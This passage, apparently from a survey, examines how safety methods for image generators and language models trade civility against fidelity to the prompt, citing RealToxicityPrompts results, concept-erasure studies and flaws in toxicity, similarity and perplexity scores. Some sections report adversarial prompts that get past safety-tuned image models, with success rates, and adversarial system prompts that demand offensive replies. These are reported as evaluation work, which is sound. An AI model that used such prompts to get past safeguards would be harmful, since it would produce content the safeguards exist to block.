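Image generators are useful for studying this because many have a separate setting for how closely to follow the prompt. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of perhaps 50 steps. At each step, a network estimates the noise in the current image z, given the prompt c.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to make this estimate both with the prompt, ε(z, c), and without it, ε(z), by leaving out the prompt at random during training. To generate an image, they combine the two:

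guided estimate = (1 + w) × ε(z, c) − w × ε(z)

This exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. It corresponds roughly to sampling from p(z | c) × [p(z | c) / p(z)]ʷ, and the logarithm of the ratio in brackets is the PMI of image and prompt. The weight w therefore adds a direct reward for relevance to the one already in ordinary training, but it also makes the images less varied.

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to language models in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. In their human evaluation, 75% of preferences were for the assistant GPT4All with guidance rather than without it.

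When the prompt is hostile, however, guidance also favors endings that match its tone. In the invented figures for the manager, a guidance weight of 1, applied to whole endings, makes the monkey ending ten times as probable as the deadlines ending, though the two were equally probable without guidance. It also makes the museum ending even rarer. More guidance would therefore keep the text on topic but make it more insulting, unless something else discourages insults.

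Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added such a push for images. Their method makes a third noise estimate, ε(z, S), where S is a text that lists unwanted content such as hate, violence and nudity. The guided estimate becomes

ε(z) + s × [ε(z, c) − ε(z) − γ], with γ = μ × [ε(z, S) − ε(z)]

where s is the weight on the prompt and γ is the unsafe direction to subtract. The factor μ is zero wherever the prompt is not already pushing the image towards S, so the method should alter only the offending parts. In all but the strongest of four settings, the subtraction begins after several steps, once the prompt has determined the overall composition. For a prompt that would have produced a nude, the medium setting might add a bikini, and the stronger settings something more like a dress.

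To test it, they collected 4,703 prompts that users had written for image generators, in seven categories including hate, violence and sexual content. They generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion, an openly available model, and used two automatic classifiers to judge them. The share of inappropriate images fell from 39% to 29% at the weakest setting, 13% at the second strongest and 9% at the strongest. The classifiers' false positive rate was also about 9%, so few of the remaining images may have been truly inappropriate.

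The method appeared to reduce relevance only slightly on ordinary captions, for which almost all images are harmless. The distance between image and prompt embeddings rose from 0.75 to 0.76. In a user study, people judged the safer image to match its caption at least as well as the original in about 60% of comparisons and preferred the original in the other 40%. These measurements don't show how much relevance the method loses on hostile prompts, because the toy case predicts hardly any loss on ordinary captions even for a method that loses a lot on hostile ones.

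Unwanted images are also only loosely related to toxic prompts. The Perspective API rated only 1.5% of the 4,703 prompts as toxic, so the unwanted content often came from the model's associations rather than the wording. For the prompt "japanese body", more than 75% of Stable Diffusion's images were nudes, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. The second-strongest setting reduced the share for "japanese body" to 12%. The prompt did not mention nudity, so removing it need not have made the images less relevant.

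### Prompt fidelity after safety changes

Under the conditioning formula, the amount to subtract varies with P, the probability that the current image will turn out unsafe. Exact conditioning multiplies the image's probability by 1 − P. For the noise estimates, this means subtracting the unsafe direction with a weight of P/(1 − P), which is about 0.05 when P is 5% and 9 when P is 90%. In *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) showed that a constant weight can give poor results or fail completely, and they adjusted the weight during generation using an estimate of P.

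Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Removal Guidance* that such odds become unstable when P is close to 1. They instead calculate a score for the unwanted concept and look for the smallest change to the prompt-guided estimate that brings the score below a threshold. If the score is already below it, they leave the estimate unchanged. They object that a fixed weight distorts harmless details when the unwanted concept is absent and still lets adversarial prompts through.

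Measuring such distortion takes more than an overall similarity score. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used TIFA, which turns about 4,000 harmless prompts into more than 25,000 questions about objects, colours, counts and other details. It then checks each generated image against the questions for its prompt. They also measured how often adversarial prompts for sexual content succeeded. The table gives some of their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Every method in it except Safe Latent Diffusion retrains the part of the model that encodes the prompt.

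| Model | Questions answered correctly (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76.3 | 67.6 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| DES | 71.6 | 1.0 |
| Adv-Unlearn | 63.1 | 0.4 |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 38.1 |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 1.2 |

DES had seemed to do little harm by the usual measures. Its embedding-based score was 25.5, against 26.5 for the unmodified model, and by another standard measure its images were slightly more realistic. But its accuracy on questions about food fell by 13 points. In some examples, the embedding-based score was higher for an image with the wrong colour or number of objects than for the correct one.

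Yousaf and colleagues traced the damage to the prompt embeddings. Retraining had moved them closer together and changed which prompts were neighbours, so that "three golden retrievers" might no longer be nearest to "three dogs". Their method, SAGE, is DES with two added penalties that preserve the distances between embeddings. It recovered most of the lost accuracy while hardly increasing the number of successful attacks.

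The test prompts were harmless, so a ban should have caused almost no loss of fidelity on them. The losses therefore come from the methods rather than an inherent conflict, and SAGE's results confirm that most of them were avoidable. Larger losses of fidelity also did not always bring more safety, since Safe-CLIP had the lowest accuracy in the table and still let through more than a third of the attacks.

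*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "red car" from a model can also spoil its images of a red bus. The trade-off varies by model. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) reports that strengthening a safety adjustment reduced the similarity between images and harmless prompts only slightly for the image generator Flux1-Schnell but more sharply for Z-Image.

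*SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) gives a theorem that explains why a method should be selective. The theorem uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. To lower a prompt's average risk score from 0.55 to 0.05, a method must change the distribution of images by a total variation of at least 0.50. If the prompt's average risk is already 0.05 or less, the method need not change anything.

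They therefore leave the image generator unchanged and rewrite only risky prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this reduced the share of inappropriate images for Schramowski and colleagues' prompts from 36% to 6% and left 97.7% of 3,000 harmless captions unaltered. Among the methods they compared, those with larger safety gains tended to make larger changes on harmless captions. Their theorem does not require that pattern, which suggests that many methods intervene unnecessarily.

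*OVERT* (2025), which tests whether image generators refuse harmless requests, found that rewriting the requests often reduced refusals but made the images less faithful to what the user had asked for. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that preserving a request's meaning may conflict with the safety target when the unsafe content is inseparable from what the user wants. In the toy case, the probability of civil text on the subject would then be near zero, and the penalty in nats would grow without bound as that probability approached zero.

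## How closely model output tracks the toxicity of the prompt

Ruling out toxic text changes a model's output more when a hostile prompt further lowers Z(x), the probability that the unmodified model's continuation is non-toxic. Nearly every model that researchers have compared produces more toxic text after toxic prompts, but the size of the effect varies widely with the model and with how toxic output is counted.

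### RealToxicityPrompts and its first results

Gehman and colleagues took their sentences from the OpenWebText Corpus, a collection of web pages linked on Reddit. Because a random sample would have contained little toxic text, they drew 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of toxicity score, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They then cut each sentence in half, used the first half as the prompt, and scored the halves separately. Half of the full sentences score at least 0.5, but only 22% of the prompts do (21,744 toxic and 77,272 non-toxic).

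"RealToxicityPrompts" (2020) tested five base models, all now obsolete. OpenAI had trained GPT-1 on books and GPT-2 on web pages. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), was more than a thousand times as large as the version of GPT-2 tested. CTRL, which takes a code specifying the kind of text to write, was tested with one code for general web text and another for Wikipedia, and counted as two models.

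| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (web) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

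With no prompt, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.33, and even the non-toxic prompts raised it. One likely reason is that many of them are the first halves of sentences whose second halves are toxic.

These figures understate the difference between the two groups of prompts. If every prompt in a group carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.88 over 25 tries would mean that 8.1% of individual continuations were toxic, and 0.48 would mean 2.6%. That is a ratio of about three to one, while the ratio of the toxicity probabilities is less than two to one. The true shares must be somewhat higher, because a very risky prompt can produce many toxic continuations but counts only once toward the toxicity probability.

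In a recent replication, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) ran the same small version of GPT-2 on part of RTP, with one continuation per prompt. About 4.2% of the continuations of non-toxic prompts were toxic. If all these prompts were equally risky, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would be 0.66, well above the 0.48 that Gehman and colleagues found. The risk is therefore probably concentrated in a minority of prompts, although the two figures are only roughly comparable because Jigsaw has retrained its scorer since 2020.

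More recent models also differ in how they respond to the same prompt. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) describes a test that ran a LLaMA and an OLMo model 100 times on each of the first 1,000 RTP prompts. The vast majority of prompts were unlikely to produce toxic text. The prompt that most often drew toxic text from LLaMA did so in 27 of 100 runs, but in only 3 of 100 with OLMo. At those rates, the probability of at least one toxic output in 25 tries would be nearly 1 for LLaMA and 0.53 for OLMo, so the ninefold difference in a single run would shrink to less than twofold.

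Modern base models still produce toxic text after very toxic prompts. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave seven open models toxic and non-toxic prompts from the DecodingTrust benchmark, whose toxic prompts come from RTP. They report toxicity probabilities of 96% to 99.5% after toxic prompts and 10% to 22% after non-toxic ones for the base versions of Gemma, Bloom, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

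This metric is described as an average toxicity score, but an average of 98% is impossible when the average maximum is 0.84. It is more likely the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The contrast between the two groups of prompts is clear either way, but the percentages cannot be compared with those from 2020.

### Why the human-written halves are a poor baseline

The original human-written sentences show no such pattern. Across RTP, the toxicity of a sentence's first half has a correlation of −0.08 with the toxicity of its second half. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship. People who began a sentence toxically were therefore very slightly less likely to end it toxically.

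*GLaM* (2021) compared the toxicity of model continuations with that of human ones. The researchers sampled 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and had their model write 25 continuations of each, up to 100 tokens long. As the prompts became more toxic, the model's continuations did too, while the human ones became slightly less toxic. The paper treats this as a sign that language models are sometimes too strongly influenced by their prompts.

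The pattern in the human-written text may come from how Gehman and colleagues chose their sentences. If toxic beginnings and endings did not go together on the web, it would be puzzling for model output to track the toxicity of the prompt, since the training loss rewards a model only for links that exist in its data.

Suppose that each half of a sentence is toxic with probability 0.1, independently of the other half. Of 1,000 sentences, 10 are toxic in both halves, 90 only in the first, 90 only in the second, and 810 in neither. If we keep only the 190 sentences with some toxicity, the second half is toxic in all 90 sentences whose first half is not, but in only 10 of the 100 whose first half is. The correlation between the halves is −0.9 among the kept sentences, although the halves are independent across all 1,000.

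RTP includes mild sentences as well, so its selection effect is weaker, but it can still hide a real link. Suppose now that toxic halves do attract each other. Of 1,000 sentences, 30 are toxic in both halves, 70 only in the first, 70 only in the second, and 830 in neither. A balanced sample takes all 170 toxic sentences and 170 of the civil ones:

| First half | Second half toxic, all sentences | Second half toxic, balanced sample |
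|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Civil | 70 of 900 (8%) | 70 of 240 (29%) |

On this imaginary web, a toxic beginning makes a toxic ending almost four times as likely. In the balanced sample, the two are almost unrelated. A model that had learned the full text perfectly would give toxic endings to 30% of toxic prompts and 8% of civil ones. Compared with the balanced sample, it would appear to follow its prompts far more than people do, even though it matched people's writing exactly.

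*GLaM* gives part of this explanation. It attributes the high toxicity of human endings after mild prompts to the sampling, and says that toxicity in these sentences tends to come late. Average toxicity scores in RTP are consistent with the second point, at 0.29 for first halves and 0.38 for second halves.

The human curve is therefore not a fair baseline for judging whether models follow a prompt's toxicity too closely or by the right amount. A fair test would choose prompts without regard to the text that came after them, then compare the model's continuations with the human ones.

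### Larger models follow more closely

If following a prompt is part of predicting text well, larger models should follow prompts more closely. DeepMind tested this in 2021 on a tenth of the RTP prompts, using its Gopher family of base models, which ranged from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. The larger models' continuations matched the toxicity of the prompts more closely. After toxic prompts, the toxicity of the continuations rose with model size up to about 7.1 billion parameters and then levelled off. Without a prompt, the models' output was slightly less toxic than their training data, and its low toxicity did not increase with model size.

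The same responsiveness to prompts can also make output less toxic. When the DeepMind researchers put a description of a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant before the conversation, toxicity no longer rose with model size. From 117 million parameters upwards, it tended to fall slightly as models grew, except after the most toxic prompts.

Anthropic found much the same in 2021, using 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic RTP prompts and a different automatic scorer. With only the prompt in the context, the toxicity of the output rose steadily with model size for both groups of prompts. Placing fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant before each prompt reduced toxicity, and after toxic prompts the reduction was greater for larger models. None of the conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request, so the models had picked up a general manner.

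The rise after non-toxic prompts may occur because larger models are better at recognising openings that tend to lead to toxic endings, and RTP contains many such openings. Better tone matching alone may not explain the rise.

Comparisons between unrelated models hide the effect of model size on toxicity. In 2020, GPT-3 had almost the same toxicity probabilities as the far smaller GPT-2, but OpenAI had trained them on different data. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, found a correlation of only 0.015 between size and toxicity across many base models. They also found that toxicity rose with size among the Pythia models, which share training data and differ mainly in size, and levelled off near 2.8 billion parameters. The Pythia models with more than a billion parameters were at least 0.3 standard deviations more toxic than the smallest, which has 70 million.

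Among the safety-trained models tested, size had no consistent effect on toxicity. As the models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the toxicity of Llama 2's chat versions fell slightly and then rose slightly, while that of another family, Tulu 2, did the opposite.

### What instruction and preference training change

Jain and colleagues built their benchmark of 425,000 prompts in 17 languages because nearly all earlier tests had been in English. Each prompt is the first half of a document rather than of a sentence, so the prompts average about 400 tokens, compared with 12 in RTP. The team ran 62 models on 5,000 prompts per language and generated ten continuations per prompt. Like Gehman and colleagues, they chose the texts by overall toxicity before cutting them in half, so the human-written second halves would again make a poor baseline.

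Across all models, the correlation between the toxicity of the prompt and that of the continuation was 0.49. Toxic continuations of mild prompts and mild continuations of toxic ones were both present. The correlation was 0.65 for base models, 0.44 for instruction-tuned ones and 0.49 for those with preference alignment. When they separated the prompts by toxicity, they obtained these correlations for the further-trained models:

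| Models | All prompts | Low-toxicity prompts | High-toxicity prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Preference-aligned | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

Part of the drop from the first column is expected, because correlations tend to shrink when the data cover a narrower range. If the prompts were spread evenly and the link were a straight line with the same scatter throughout, halving the range would reduce 0.49 to about 0.27 and 0.44 to about 0.24. The actual correlations are lower than this for high-toxicity prompts and higher for low-toxicity prompts, so the link does seem to weaken where the prompts are most toxic, though by less than the fall from 0.49 to 0.16 suggests.

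A model's output can be toxic even if its toxicity correlates only weakly with that of the prompt. A program that gave every prompt the same reply would have a correlation of zero, whether the reply was insulting or harmless. Base models had an average toxicity of 0.28, and models with either kind of further training averaged about 0.4 standard deviations lower. Together with the correlations, this fits the interpretation that Jain and colleagues favour, that preference-aligned models still adopt the tone of mild prompts but are better protected against very toxic ones.

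Preference alignment does not always weaken the correlation between prompt toxicity and output toxicity. The correlation was 0.68 for the Archangel models, a family built to compare alignment methods, close to the 0.71 for the Pythia base models. It was about 0.3 for Qwen and Tulu 2. Jain and colleagues found little difference in average toxicity between alignment methods applied to the same data, and suggest that the choice of preference data may matter more.

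The correlation also differed between languages. It was about 0.6 in English, Czech and Hindi, and below 0.4 in Russian, Chinese and Swedish. These differences are hard to interpret because the researchers found too few toxic prompts in nine languages and translated some to make up the shortfall. Output length also complicates the results, since a model that writes little has few chances to produce toxic text. The smallest model in one multilingual family had among the lowest toxicity scores, but its continuations averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

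More recent tests have found that instruction-tuned models are less toxic than base models, but their estimates of how toxic they are differ widely. Zhang and colleagues report a toxicity probability of 63% after toxic prompts for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compared with 99% for its base version. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a probability of 3.2% for the same instruction-tuned model on toxic prompts from the same benchmark.

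The two results may be less contradictory than they look. Kini and colleagues measured the share of individual responses that were toxic. If each response had a 3.2% chance of being toxic, 25 tries would produce at least one toxic response for about 56% of prompts. Differences in the instructions around the prompt could explain the remaining gap.

The result also depends on which prompts are used. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that 39.5% of this model's responses were toxic on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups that mostly avoid slurs and profanity. For three other instruction-tuned models, the share was 34% to 38%. Evidently, a hostile stereotype in polite wording can also lead to toxic output, and a correlation based on the prompt's toxicity score may miss this.

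### Reasoning models

Since 2024, developers have increasingly trained assistants to write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps with mathematics and programming. Kini and colleagues tested whether this extra training preserves the civility a model learned from instruction tuning. They compared each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned model that was the same size but lacked the extra training.

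The researchers told the models to complete each of 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) in about 150 words. The system prompt was neutral, adversarial (for example, demanding swear words or offensive replies) or non-toxic (forbidding toxic content). They scored only the final answer, not the intermediate steps.

Each reasoning model had learned by imitating worked examples of reasoning, by reinforcement learning, or by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one. Kini and colleagues report average toxicity scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The instruction-tuned models averaged 17.7 with the neutral system prompt and 13.5 with the one that forbade toxic content. With the same change of prompt, the average fell from 41.9 to 40.9 for imitation, from 31.4 to 20.9 for reinforcement learning, and from 20.3 to 13.8 for distillation.

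Those comparisons all use the same average of five instruction-tuned models, although each kind of training covered a different set of model sizes. Comparing each reasoning model with its own instruction-tuned counterpart is fairer. Each cell in this table shows the average toxicity of the instruction-tuned models, followed by that of the matching reasoning models.

| Training for reasoning | Neutral system prompt | Adversarial system prompt | Non-toxic system prompt |
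|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples (3 models) | 24 → 42 | 48 → 49 | 19 → 41 |
| Reinforcement learning (3 models) | 10 → 31 | 23 → 45 | 7 → 21 |
| Distillation (4 models) | 20 → 20 | 38 → 45 | 16 → 14 |

Kini and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as having a milder effect than worked examples, but in the matched comparison its effect is slightly larger with a neutral system prompt (22 points against 18) and much larger with an adversarial one. The models trained on worked examples stand out because the instruction to avoid toxic content lowered their average by only one point.

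Two of the four distilled models were less toxic than their counterparts under all three kinds of system prompt, and the other two were more toxic under all three. Of the latter, the one based on Llama went from 8 to 50 with an adversarial system prompt. Learning to reason therefore does not necessarily make a model follow toxic prompts more closely, but training that doesn't address civility can make a model less civil.

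For the smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, Kini and colleagues also estimated the KL divergence between each reasoning model and its counterpart. With the neutral system prompt, it was about 474 for the model trained on worked examples, 357 for distillation and 346 for reinforcement learning. The model trained on worked examples also had the largest increase in toxicity. By comparison, banning toxic text produces a divergence of only 2.3 nats even when just one continuation in ten is civil. Most of the measured divergence must therefore come from other changes in the text. Kini and colleagues point out that small differences per token add up over a long passage of reasoning.

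These figures come only from open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The assistants most people use in 2026 are much larger and have had different safety training, so the figures are a poor guide to their behaviour.

### From a correlation to a cause

In all these tests the researchers choose the prompts, so a difference in output between toxic and non-toxic prompts must come from the prompts or from chance. The tests do not show which feature of the prompts is responsible, because a toxic prompt is likely to differ from a non-toxic one in subject and source as well as tone.

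Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which all five of their original models produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others were innocuous but contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a phrase, such as "full of". A prompt with a low toxicity score can therefore still lead a model to produce toxic text.

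Zhang and colleagues examined some of the most toxic responses and found that the type of toxicity in the prompt, such as profanity or insult, often carried over into the response, but its severity followed no consistent pattern. Because they selected only responses with a toxicity score of at least 0.7, their sample can't be used to estimate how often a model carries over the toxicity rather than replying civilly.

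A more direct approach is to change one part of a prompt and keep the rest. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* uses this approach to find the parts of a prompt that cause toxic output. If replacing "useless" with "inexperienced" made insults less common in continuations of the line about the manager, the original wording would be at least partly responsible for the insults, since the subject would be nearly the same.

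A correlation also doesn't measure how hard it is to get a civil continuation. The share of toxic responses is more useful for this because it estimates the average of 1 − Z over the prompts. In tests by Kini and colleagues, no model gave toxic responses more than 45% of the time with the neutral system prompt. If all prompts were alike, a 45% share would make Z 0.55, and getting a civil response by resampling would take about 1.8 tries on average. With an adversarial system prompt, one model gave toxic responses 80% of the time, which would mean about five tries. The true averages would be higher because some prompts are harder than others.

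Even so, a civil response may be a refusal or a change of subject. Researchers would have to score the relevance of civil and toxic continuations of the same prompts separately to find out whether the civil ones are less relevant, as they are in the earlier toy case.

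## What scores for toxicity, fluency and relevance measure

The usual scores can exaggerate the conflict between civility and relevance. A toxicity scorer may flag civil text because of its subject. A similarity score may count shared hostility as similarity in meaning, and perplexity may rise just because a continuation is more polite than its prompt.

### Perspective scores and human judgement

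In RTP, Gehman and colleagues compare the Perspective API's toxicity labels with labels from three of the researchers. On 100 human-written web documents, the two sets of labels agreed in 88% of cases, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 texts from GPT-2, agreement fell to 80% and the correlation to 0.65. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation that the scores and the judgements have in common, 69% for human text and 42% for model text. Perspective is therefore less reliable on model text, which is what detoxification researchers use it to score.

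One likely reason that Perspective API's toxicity scores can differ from human ratings is that Jigsaw trained it on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. The short continuations in RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) tests also contribute. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that 20 tokens can be too few to judge, and that cutting text off mid-word can turn a harmless word into "ass". They found that scores and human ratings tended to agree better on longer continuations.

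Perspective also scores each text without its context. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that it labels counterspeech, which objects to abuse, as hateful. For example, the reply "Nobody should call a manager useless" is civil and relevant, but it repeats the insult. If the scorer counts such replies as toxic, only continuations that avoid the subject will pass as civil, and the conflict between relevance and civility will look worse than it is. Perspective also often misses hostility in polite wording, which makes relevant text look more civil than it is.

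The best-known errors of Jigsaw's toxicity scorer concern identity and dialect. In Jigsaw's early tests, it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so a scorer can learn to associate the names of these groups with toxicity. It also tends to give higher toxicity scores to text in African American English (AAE). Hartmann and colleagues note that outsiders cannot trace the cause of such errors because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training data or how.

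### False positives after strong detoxification

Welbl and colleagues studied how these errors affect a model optimised against the scores. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web text, and others on versions of C4 without the documents that scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. They also filtered the output by generating up to four continuations and stopping at the first that a separate classifier rated almost certainly civil. Together, the strictest training filter and the output filter cut the toxicity probability after toxic prompts from 0.87 to 0.08.

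At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per setting, judging whether it added to the toxicity of the prompt. The average human rating fell along with the automatic score, so the methods made the output more civil. But after strong detoxification, most continuations that Perspective still rated as likely toxic were false positives. Among the outputs scoring above 0.5 from the most strictly filtered model, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

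As a model's output becomes less toxic, false positives make up a larger share of the texts a toxicity scorer flags. Suppose a scorer flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of civil ones. If 10% of the output is toxic, about one flagged text in six is civil. If a method cuts the toxic share to 0.5%, about four in five texts flagged by the same scorer are civil. Lowering the score further then mostly means removing civil text. If the scorer flags that text because of its subject, removing it makes the output less relevant and almost no less toxic.

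Hartmann and colleagues describe a related circularity. Researchers trained some detoxification methods on data labeled with Perspective scores, then used Perspective to evaluate the results. A method that has learned Perspective's errors therefore scores well when it repeats them.

Filtering also harmed the model in ways that the scorer did not cause. The strictest training filter raised the loss by 0.9 nats per token on documents with a toxicity score of at least 0.5, largely as intended, but it also raised the loss by 0.17 nats on documents that scored below 0.1. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, which shows that the model had become worse at using context in general. Some of this may be due to the smaller training set, although Welbl and colleagues saw no signs of overfitting.

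The raters judged relevance by whether each continuation matched its prompt in topic and style, and no method differed from the original model by more than 1%. This suggests that detoxification need not reduce relevance much on average. However, most RTP prompts are not toxic, so relevance could fall more on the toxic ones without changing the average much.

### Dialect and the loss of relevance

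Welbl and colleagues also used tweets as prompts, some in AAE and some in what they call White-aligned English (WAE). People rated 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect.

| Model | Dialect of prompt | Toxicity probability (Perspective) | Average toxicity (human ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | AAE | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Original | WAE | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Strictest training filter | AAE | 0.22 | 0.02 |
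| Strictest training filter | WAE | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The two score columns use different measures, but dialects can be compared within each column. Perspective scores differ clearly between dialects for both models, while the differences in human ratings are no larger than expected from their standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested whether such errors make outputs less relevant. They applied four methods to a medium-sized GPT-2. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments, and another kept the least toxic of ten outputs. The other two, PPLM and GeDi, steer the model during generation, PPLM with a toxicity classifier and GeDi with a second language model. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in AAE and 50 in WAE, from a collection that pairs each tweet with an equivalent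 in the other dialect.

Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2 and chose the better one separately for toxicity, topicality, fluency and style. All four methods reduced toxicity, but more than 80% of annotators found GeDi's text less topical than the original model's. Annotators judged topicality separately from toxicity, so this result is evidence of a real loss of relevance. Part of that loss may be due to the training data, which consisted of comments rather than tweets.

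The loss of topicality was greater on AAE prompts, where the crowdworkers found all the detoxified models less topical than the original and preferred GeDi's topicality only half as often as on WAE prompts. The AAE and WAE tweets have equivalent meanings, so subject matter is unlikely to explain the difference. Xu and colleagues attribute it to labels that wrongly associate AAE with toxicity. This part of the apparent conflict between following a prompt and avoiding toxic output comes from the scorer, and better labels could remove it.

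Stronger control made the bias worse. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE tweets as on WAE tweets. With strong GeDi control, it was almost 400 times as high.

### Similarity rewards a matching tone

Semantic similarity is meant to measure relevance, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge a serious flaw in it. When a model continues a toxic prompt with toxic text, the similarity rises because the continuation resembles the toxic part of the prompt. They conclude that a higher score can be a bad sign in this setting. A drop in similarity may mean that a method has removed the toxicity, as intended.

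Suppose an embedding has three numbers, for how much a text is about managers, how hostile it is and how much it is about museums. The opening "Our new manager is so useless that" might be (4, 3, 0). The monkey ending might be (3, 4, 0), which gives it a cosine with the prompt of 24/25, or 0.96. The deadlines ending is entirely about the manager's work and contains no hostility, so it might be (5, 0, 0), with a cosine of 20/25, or 0.80. If the hostility number is left out of all three, both endings have a cosine of 1 with the prompt, so the whole difference between their scores comes from hostility.

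Hostility also raises the score when it has nothing to do with the subject. A stream of abuse that never mentions the manager, (0, 5, 0), has a cosine of 0.60. The museum ending, (0, 0, 5), still scores 0, so similarity can detect a complete change of subject, but it is much less useful for comparing a hostile continuation with a civil one. Researchers cannot simply remove the tone, because real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and none of them is labelled "hostility".

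### Perplexity penalises an unexpected tone

Researchers often measure fluency by calculating the perplexity of a model's output with a second language model. In *KEST*, which presents a method for training a model partly on text it has generated, Feng, Yi and colleagues (2023) argue that this measure is unfair to civil text if the second model tends to be toxic. In their detoxification test, KEST's output was the least toxic, but its perplexity under GPT2-XL was higher than that of similar methods. They attribute this to GPT2-XL giving toxic phrases a higher probability than civil ones after the test's prompts. Human raters found no significant difference in fluency between KEST and a simpler baseline.

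The test used 203 prompts that tend to lead to toxic continuations but themselves score below 0.5 for toxicity. The experiment did not test toxic prompts, but the argument should apply to them at least as strongly, since they usually make toxic text even more probable.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the scoring model gives toxic continuations of the opening about the manager a total probability of 0.9 and civil ones 0.1. Suppose also that the monkey and deadlines endings are 12 tokens long, and that each has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ once the tone is fixed. The probability of the monkey ending is then 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ and that of the deadlines ending 0.1 × 10⁻¹⁵. The table gives the resulting perplexities, next to the similarities from the previous example:

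| Ending | Similarity to prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained monkey | 0.96 | 17.9 |
| Missed deadlines | 0.80 | 21.5 |

Suppose a model produces the two endings equally often, and a method makes it produce only the deadlines ending. The average similarity falls from 0.88 to 0.80, and the average perplexity rises from 19.7 to 21.5. Every remaining continuation is about the manager and reads well, although the usual reading of these scores is that the method has made the text less relevant and less fluent.

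High perplexity can still be a sign of incoherent text. Tang and colleagues report a perplexity of 200 for GeDi's output, compared with 41 for the unmodified GPT2-XL. Over 20 tokens, that makes the text about 5 × 10¹³ times less probable. In the deadlines example, the tone made the ending only nine times less probable. An unexpected tone cannot plausibly explain a gap this large, though civil text may also be more varied than abuse. A few garbled outputs could raise the average a great deal, but they would be real faults too. Human raters also found GeDi's text much less coherent than text from Tang and colleagues' own method.

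A classifier of grammatical acceptability did not detect the problem, because a sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense after its prompt. The classifier rated 77% of GeDi's output as fluent, slightly more than the 75% for the unmodified model.

Perplexity can also fail to show damage. Some researchers measure the detoxified model's own perplexity on a fixed set of human-written texts. Welbl and colleagues proved that an output filter that accepts every text with probability at least ε raises the loss on an n-token text by at most −(ln ε)/n per token. If a filter rejects 99% of texts about female actors, the loss on a 100-token text rises by at most 0.046 nats per token and the perplexity by less than 5%, yet the model writes about female actors roughly a hundredth as often. The total increase in nats is the same kind of penalty as the −ln Z of a ban on toxic text, and dividing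 it by the text's length makes it look negligible.

### Published results that did not hold up

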